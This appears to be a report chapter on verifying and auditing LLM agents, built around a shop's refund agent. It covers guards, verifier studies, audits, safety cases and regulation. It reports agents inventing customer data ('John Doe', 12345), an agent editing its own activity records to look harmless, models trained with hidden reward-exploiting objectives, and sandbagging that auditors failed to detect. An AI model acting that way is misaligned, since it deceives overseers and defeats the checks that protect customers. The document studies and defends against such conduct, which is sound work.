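CaMeL was designed mainly for an assistant that works for an honest user, but the refund agent's customers are strangers. If an impostor made the trusted request, the program would carry it out. The shop would therefore have to write the program itself, or derive it from its own policy, and treat everything the customer types as data. This works better for a routine task like a refund than for an open-ended conversation, where the agent must read the data before it can plan its steps.

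### Testing the scaffold with a scripted model

Proofs about a guard assume that programmers have connected it correctly, which ordinary software tests can check. In *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) replace the model with a mock, a stand-in that returns preset outputs. The test records the trace and compares it with the expected behaviour. Using a mock makes the test cheap and repeatable, so developers can run it after every change to the code.

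At the shop, a mock model could request `process_refund` as its first action. The test passes if the trace contains a blocked call and no payment. A real model might take thousands of conversations to make that request. The guard has two states and three relevant events (a match, a failed check and a refund request), so six short tests cover every combination.

These tests show that the scaffold handles a bad request correctly, but not how often a real model makes one. The shop needs to know both, because a guard that blocks one refund a month is a sensible precaution, while one that blocks fifty a day suggests that the model does not follow its instructions.

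### The verifier tax

Blocking a bad action does not finish the customer's task. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, measured what happens next, using $\tau$-bench and two small open models. They split the share of tasks that an agent completes into two parts:

$$\text{success rate} = \text{safe success rate} + \text{unsafe success rate}$$

An unsafe success reaches the right final database but breaks a rule on the way. In their main comparison, a verifier with the policy text examined each proposed action, and the agent could revise a rejected one up to three times. For GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks, the verifier caught 94.1% of the actions that broke the policy. The safe success rates barely moved:

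| Model | Tasks | Safe success, no verifier | Safe success, with verifier | All successes, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Airline | 0.0% | 0.0% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Retail | 0.0% | 0.6% | 21.5% |
| GLM-4-9B | Airline | 0.7% | 4.7% | 25.3% |
| GLM-4-9B | Retail | 2.6% | 2.9% | 5.5% |

Safe success was below 3% even without the verifier, and overall success hardly changed when it was added, so the table does not support the conclusion readers sometimes draw that enforcement ruins an agent's usefulness. The "tax" is the extra computation spent on checking. Agents with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, with almost no benefit to customers.

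The study also does not test formal rules, because its verifier is the same language model as the agent, with a different prompt. If the verifier rejects three proposals in a row, the system accepts the last one so that the conversation can continue. This happened in only 28 runs, but the exception means the system cannot guarantee that rejected proposals are blocked.

How the agents departed from the policy matters more for formal rules. In its retail runs, GPT-OSS-20B never changed an order before an identity check, but in 93.7% of them it used data that the audit classed as invented or ungrounded. In one run without a verifier, a customer asked to change a delivery address but was reluctant to give any personal details. The agent called the identity tool with the name "John Doe" and the zip code 12345. The simulated shop accepted these details, and the benchmark scored the task as a success.

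The verifier would probably have approved that call. Its instructions were to approve every tool that searches for a customer, since an agent needs those tools to verify anyone. The 93.7% may be somewhat too high, because Sah and colleagues count as a violation any identifier that does not come from the shop's own records. Read literally, that definition includes an order number typed by an honest customer.

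### When the agent keeps the rule and defeats its purpose

The two-state guard has the same weakness. Suppose an impostor gives only Ann's order number. The agent calls `lookup_order`, finds Ann's name and zip code in the result, and passes them to `verify_identity`. The service reports a match, the guard unlocks, and the refund goes through. The trace satisfies the formula, and the proof about the guard is still correct, but the shop has not established that the person typing is Ann.

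Agent-C's authentication rule closes part of this gap by requiring that the verified customer own the order, so "John Doe" could not have accessed someone else's order. It would not stop the impostor who had Ann's order number. A similar gap affects policies that require the customer's explicit approval. For these, Kamath and colleagues gave the agent a tool called `action_confirmed`, which only records that the customer agreed. A model that calls the tool without asking the customer still satisfies the formal rule.

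Sah and colleagues propose that code should trace each identifier back to its source and reject any that the model made up. For the shop, the rule should be stricter and require the name and zip code to come from the customer's own messages. A guard can check this by comparing the arguments of `verify_identity` with what the customer typed. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) examines formal monitors on recorded runs, including about 36,700 from AgentDojo. It concludes that rules about an agent's history require trustworthy records of where its data came from, which many existing logs were not designed to provide.

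A simpler solution is to take identity checks away from the model. If customers log in through the shop's website before the chat opens, ordinary code sets the guard's state, so it no longer depends on details the model might invent. The remaining risk is a stolen password, which no rule about tool calls can detect.

### Guards that made agents more successful

Reddy and colleagues used plain code and obtained a much better result than the verifier-tax study. The tools in the airline tasks of $\tau^2$-bench accept any well-formed request, even one that the airline's policy forbids. In 78% of the failures of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, the final database was wrong although no tool had reported an error. The researchers added four short checks that read the database before each change and block the change if it would break a specific rule.

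| Agent | Success without checks | Success with checks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, 250 runs each | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, replication, 750 runs each | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.2, 250 runs each | 61.2% | 71.6% |

Blocking can raise the success rate because a forbidden change often makes the task impossible to complete correctly. Once an agent has wrongly cancelled a ticket, nothing it says afterwards restores the database. If a check stops the cancellation, the agent can still explain the policy to the customer and pass. Most of the improvement came from tasks in which a check blocked something, where GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%.

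One of the four checks, which tests whether a booking can be cancelled, accounted for nearly all of the gain and was right all 161 times it blocked a call. Another was right only 5% of the time. All four were deterministic code, so a formal rule can run exactly as written and still encode the wrong condition. A team should count a check's mistaken blocks just as it counts a learned monitor's false alarms.

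Similar checks added little on the retail tasks because the retail tools already block forbidden changes. The shop could do the same by making `process_refund` require a record of a successful identity check before it pays. The rule would then apply to any agent that used the tool, even if its developer had forgotten to install a guard.

These studies disagree partly because they counted different things. Agent-C and the verifier-tax study by Sah and colleagues both used $\tau$-bench's 115 retail tasks, but Agent-C counted only violations of the rules it had encoded, while the verifier-tax study also counted ungrounded data. The same traces could score well on the first measure and zero on the second. The studies also used different models and gave agents different feedback after blocking an action. No study has yet run a formal guard and an LLM verifier on the same model and scored both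 by the stricter definition.

The evidence about effectiveness is thin. Dantas and colleagues used GRADE, a scale from medicine, to rate nine main claims from their 38 studies. They gave seven the lowest rating, "very low", which means further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. Each claim rests on one or two studies in narrow domains, and the claim about the verifier tax rests on a single study that nobody had independently replicated. The ratings apply to measured effects, such as how many tasks an agent completes under a guard. They do not weaken the proof that a locked guard pays nobody, because that proof depends on the scaffold's code, not on a sample of runs.

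## Audits and the argument from mixed evidence

A proof that a locked guard pays nobody does not establish whether the shop has installed the guard in the version customers use, who can switch it off, or whether the testers reported every failure they saw. Settling these questions requires examining the shop as well as its software, which is the purpose of an audit.

### The parts of an audit

An audit has five parts, which for the refund agent might look like this:

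- The criteria are the written requirements, such as "no refund before a successful identity check" and "two people approve every change to the prompt".
- The scope is what the auditor examines, for example the web chat from September to November, but not the telephone line.
- The evidence includes the guard's code, a sample of traces, test results and interviews with staff.
- The auditor is a named person or firm that answers for the result.
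- The conclusion says whether the agent meets each criterion, and on what assumptions.

An evaluation only has to produce evidence. If 300 simulated conversations contain no early refund, the evaluator reports that result. An auditor has to decide whether the result is good enough, and two auditors could disagree because one thinks a 1% limit is too loose for an agent that handles money.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable models. It uses "verification" much more loosely than the term "formal verification" does, to mean checking whether any claim is true, such as a claim about how much computing power a company used in training. Its definition of an audit also requires access to non-public information, so testing only the public version of a chatbot doesn't count.

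### Internal, contracted and independent auditors

Internal auditors know where to look and can usually see everything, but the company that employs them earns money by releasing the product. A contracted auditor is from outside the company, but the company still chooses the firm, agrees the scope and pays for the audit. A fully independent auditor answers to someone else, such as a regulator, and the company cannot choose or dismiss them.

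Most outside reviewers of AI companies fall between the last two descriptions. Brundage and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, these reviewers depended on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding.

### What the auditor can see

| Access | What an auditor of the refund agent could do | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Pose as a customer and read the replies | Whether the identity check ran before the refund |
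| Full traces | Check the order of every tool call | Faults that no recorded session triggered |
| Weights and training records | Search the model for weaknesses and retrain copies of it | How staff run the system |
| Company procedures | Find out who can change the prompt or disable the guard | Faults inside the model |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than a model's outputs. There are too many possible inputs to try, so auditors who see only outputs have to guess which inputs matter. They also cannot test the model separately from the filters around it. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. With access to the weights ("white-box" access), auditors can calculate which changes to an input make a failure more likely, and can train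 the model further to reveal abilities it does not normally show. With documents and internal test results ("outside-the-box" access), they can target their tests better.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least the system's outputs. Outputs are concrete evidence about the system itself, they can be examined for any model, and an auditor can easily repeat a query. The two papers are compatible, since outputs can be necessary for an audit without being sufficient. Outputs are good evidence only if the auditor is querying the same model, with the same prompt and filters, that customers use, and an auditor who sees only outputs has to take the company's word for that.

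These arguments were mostly about models. An agent also leaves traces, which are more useful than weights for checking the refund rule because a program can verify the order of the calls in seconds, and nobody can read that order from the weights.

Even unlimited access to one system can produce a misleading audit. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating a part as if it represented the whole, and describe four ways it happens. All four could occur at the shop:

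- The auditor examines the web chat, and the shop runs a second, looser agent for telephone orders.
- Staff change the prompt a week after the audit.
- `lookup_order` and `verify_identity` each work correctly, but together they let an impostor pass by repeating details that the first tool returned.
- The chat is secure, but the payment system's password is in a folder that every employee can open.

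To deal with later changes, they recommend that an audit's conclusion state its conditions and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold.

### Auditing the traces

An auditor with a month of traces would start with automatic scanning. A short program can find every refund issued without a successful check beforehand, and a language model can flag sessions that look suspicious for less definite reasons. People then read a sample. After its July incident, AISI reviewed its 122 runs with automated scanning and expert reading.

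How the auditor picks the sample matters a great deal. Suppose the shop has $N = 100{,}000$ traces, and in $K = 20$ of them the agent paid an impostor who had passed the identity check. These runs obey the refund rule, so the program does not flag them. If experts read $n = 500$ traces at random, the chance that they see at least one of the 20 is about

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)^{K} = 1 - 0.995^{20} \approx 9.5\%$$

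If all 20 are among the 2,000 sessions in which the customer had just added a new card, and the experts choose their 500 from those, the chance rises to over 99%. The targeted sample is much better for finding known kinds of fraud, but it gives no estimate for the other 98,000 sessions, so an auditor also needs to read some sessions at random.

Experts can also notice contradictions that a narrow rule does not cover. In the joint exercise by Seah and colleagues, human annotators recorded whether an agent's reasoning, actions and final reply were consistent. An agent that carried out a harmful task and then said it had refused would fail this check.

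All of this depends on accurate records. During AISI's incident, an agent edited its earlier public activity to make it look harmless. The shop's scaffold should therefore write traces to storage that the agent cannot change.

### Models that audit other models

Recorded traces show only the situations that happened to arise. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that uses language models to create new ones:

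1. A person writes a short instruction, such as "see whether the agent will refund a customer who refuses to prove who they are".
2. An auditor model plays the customer and makes up the results of the agent's tools. It can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.
3. A judge model scores each transcript on a list of concerns, such as deception.
4. People read the transcripts with the worst scores.

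Anthropic first tried Petri with 111 instructions on 14 models. The scores can be used to compare models, but not to calculate what share of their faults Petri found, because nobody knows how many faults they had. Petri also has the weaknesses of model graders, and its made-up tools may lead the target model to treat the task as a test.

### Auditing games

Researchers measure a hit rate with an auditing game, in which they plant a flaw and see whether auditors who don't know what it is can find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to give answers that exploited errors in the software that scores models during training. Four teams then investigated it. The three with access to the weights and training data found the hidden objective, and the one that could only query the model did not. Four teams are a small sample, but the result is consistent with the argument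 for giving auditors deeper access.

Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic later gave the same kind of task to AI agents. An investigator agent found the planted objective in about 13% of its attempts. When another agent pooled the findings of many separate investigations, the figure rose to 42%. A different agent, which held many conversations in parallel much as Petri does, found seven of ten planted quirks. These figures date from mid-2025, so they probably underestimate what current models could do.

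Deeper access to a model does not guarantee that an audit will succeed. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (December 2025), AISI and its partners studied sandbagging, in which models deliberately do badly on tests to hide what they can do. One team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, and another team tried to identify those that did. The auditing team could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from ordinary ones, even by examining their internal activity.

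A fair game also includes clean copies, because otherwise an auditor could get a perfect hit rate by reporting a flaw in every model. The shop could run such a game by giving auditors three copies of its system, one with an extra tool, `issue_credit`, that bypasses the guard. Auditors who only chat with the agent might never trigger the tool, but anyone who reads the tool list should find it quickly. The results would still somewhat overstate how well audits work, because auditors in a game know there may be something to find.

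### Safety cases

The shop now has very different kinds of evidence, including a proof about the guard, test results, a failed red-team search and records of who changed the prompt. A safety case is a written argument that connects such evidence to a claim about safety. It breaks a top claim into sub-claims and gives the evidence and assumptions for each. Offshore oil operators in Britain have had to write safety cases since the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster.

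For the refund agent, the top claim might be that, in the web chat, at most one refund conversation in 10,000 ends with a payment to someone other than the account's owner. Four sub-claims would support it:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent pays only after the identity service reports a match | Proof about the guard, and scripted tests of its connections | There is no other route to the money |
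| 2. The details that the service checks come from the customer | Code that compares them with the customer's messages | The message log is accurate |
| 3. The service wrongly matches an impostor in at most one refund conversation in 10,000 | The service's measured error rate, and fraud reports | Future impostors resemble past ones |
| 4. Customers use the system that the auditor examined | Change records, and a daily comparison of the live prompt and code with the approved version | Nobody can bypass the change records |

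If all four are true, so is the top claim. If $d_i$ is the probability that sub-claim $i$ is false, then

$$P(\text{all sub-claims are true}) \ge 1 - (d_1 + d_2 + d_3 + d_4)$$

This holds whether or not the sub-claims are independent. If the auditor puts the doubts at 1%, 1%, 20% and 5%, the argument supports the top claim with a probability of at least 73%. Removing the 1% doubt about the guard would raise this lower bound to only 74%, while halving the 20% doubt about the identity service would raise it to 83%.

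The third sub-claim deserves that doubt. Suppose one refund conversation in 100 comes from an impostor, and the service asks for a name and zip code. Even if only 5% of impostors know those details, they succeed in

$$0.01 \times 0.05 = 0.0005$$

of conversations, or five in 10,000, which is five times the limit. Since parcels have both details printed on them, 5% is probably too low. If the shop also sent a code to the customer's phone and only 0.5% of impostors could get past it, the rate would fall to half of one in 10,000. A better language model would not change this calculation at all.

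Without the guard, the first sub-claim would be the weakest, because it would rest on test conversations. Even 300 test conversations without an early refund limit the rate of early refunds only to about 1%, which is a hundred times what the top claim allows. With the guard, the largest doubt is about the identity service instead of the model, and the shop has years of fraud records to help it assess that service.

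The numbers assigned to doubts are judgements, and people who want a product released tend to judge generously. After an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry found that a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway had undermined its safety case. One remedy is to have someone outside the project look for flaws in the argument. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about the catastrophic risks of models that automate research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). METR then wrote an updated review, which anticipated changes to Anthropic's report.

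### Aviation, where a proof can replace a test

Aviation regulators already combine proofs and tests under written rules. Their main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, lists the objectives that a developer must meet, and the list grows with the harm a failure could cause. Software whose failure could be catastrophic must meet 71 objectives. Its tests must also show that each condition in each decision can affect the outcome.

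A 2011 supplement, DO-333, allows developers to meet some of these objectives with formal proofs instead of tests or reviews. The developer must use a notation with a precise mathematical meaning and justify each assumption and the soundness of the method. Developers must still run some tests on the real hardware, because a proof about code does not cover the computer that runs it. Airbus had already replaced some tests of individual software units with proofs on the A380, under the previous version of the standard.

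The shop could treat its guard in the same way, with a proof of the two-state program and a few tests of the live installation. It could not do this for the language model, because DO-178C expects developers to trace code back to requirements, and no group of weights corresponds to "verify before refunding". A certificate for the complete agent would therefore have to depend mainly on the guard, with the model treated as a component that may request anything.

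Brundage and colleagues cite Boeing's 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019, as a warning of what can happen when regulators leave too much of the certification to the manufacturer.

### Graded levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion after very different amounts of work. To make the difference visible, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels:

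| Level | Time | Access | What it can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model, and some documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | \$300,000–\$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals, internal records and staff interviews | Problems in areas outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud | \$1 million or more |
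| 3, high | Several years | Everything, including weights and training data | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | As level 3, plus surprise inspections and checks of the hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend level 1 for all developers within about a year of the frontier, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leaders. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible, although both might become possible during 2027 with heavy investment. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

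The proposal covers companies that build models but not those that only use them. The shop would need its own, much cheaper audit. According to Brundage and colleagues, such an audit can be fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model.

### Outside reviews in 2025 and 2026

The nonprofit METR has done much of the outside reviewing so far. In October 2025 it published the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, after Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first level-1 audits. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a later pilot, which assessed the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally.

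In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access like an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Under the terms reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of its own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories.

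Reviews from before and after this change show that deeper access can leave auditors better informed but require their readers to take more on trust. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review and did neither. METR's evaluators saw far more for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and state which ones depended on redacted material.

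The deeper access led to a disagreement. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Legal duties and voluntary promises

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, to carry out and document adversarial testing, and to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to comply. Developers who follow it are expected to use independent outside evaluators, except in some cases, such as when they have searched for a qualified one and found none.

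California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, report critical incidents, and state to what extent outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. The law concerns catastrophes, such as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, so early refunds fall far outside it. New York's RAISE Act has similar aims. Brundage and colleagues judge that the EU code fully covers unintended behaviour by AI systems, but that the two state laws cover it only partly.

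Voluntary promises go further on audits. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised part of it as "police yourselves". According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that in early December the companies agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

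The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, is less specific. The Next Web reported that the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" but set no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

### Independence and confidentiality

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has.

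METR has said publicly that Anthropic's argument was inadequate and that the company may have crossed its own threshold. An evaluator that was simply loyal to Anthropic would have had little reason to do so. These disagreements are evidence of METR's honesty, but METR cannot stop a release, and its access depends on an agreement with the company it examines. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. An auditor could easily meet the first condition and still fail the second, because it has little to evaluate unless the company gives it access.

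Financial auditing shows that money can influence auditors more than friendship. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors missed or tolerated huge frauds, as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their income from a few large clients. They recommend waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and at level 3 they would require someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit.

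Companies have reasons for confidentiality, since details of a model's weak points could help criminals and details of its training could help competitors. Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, still wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outsiders can judge an evaluator's competence only if they can follow the reasoning, and that companies will otherwise find it easier to hire friendly evaluators. Redactions weaken this check most when they hide the most important evidence. A second auditor who could read the full report would restore some of the check without making the details public.

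### Whether audits should be mandatory

The main argument for a legal requirement is that voluntary audits put careful developers at a disadvantage, because they pay for the audit and risk bad publicity while careless developers can make the same safety claims without one. Brundage and colleagues add that many industries accepted strict outside checks only after a disaster. American drug makers, for example, did not need approval before selling a medicine until after a toxic preparation killed more than 100 people in 1937.

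However, an audit needs criteria, and nobody has agreed on any for the largest risks. Cotra thinks that companies' present claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute, and that evaluators should focus on producing new evidence. If a law required a pass or fail now, auditors might check whatever is easiest to check. The public might then read a pass as proof of safety, a misunderstanding that financial auditors call the "expectations gap". There are also few qualified auditors. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, said that inconsistent methods make evaluators' results hard to compare.

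These objections count more against compulsory certificates than against compulsory access. Before anyone agrees on a pass mark, a government could require developers to admit outside evaluators, protect those evaluators from dismissal, and require them to disclose what the company redacted. Certification against a narrow rule about an agent's actions need not wait. The refund rule already has a precise criterion, so a bank could require an audit against it before letting the agent move money.
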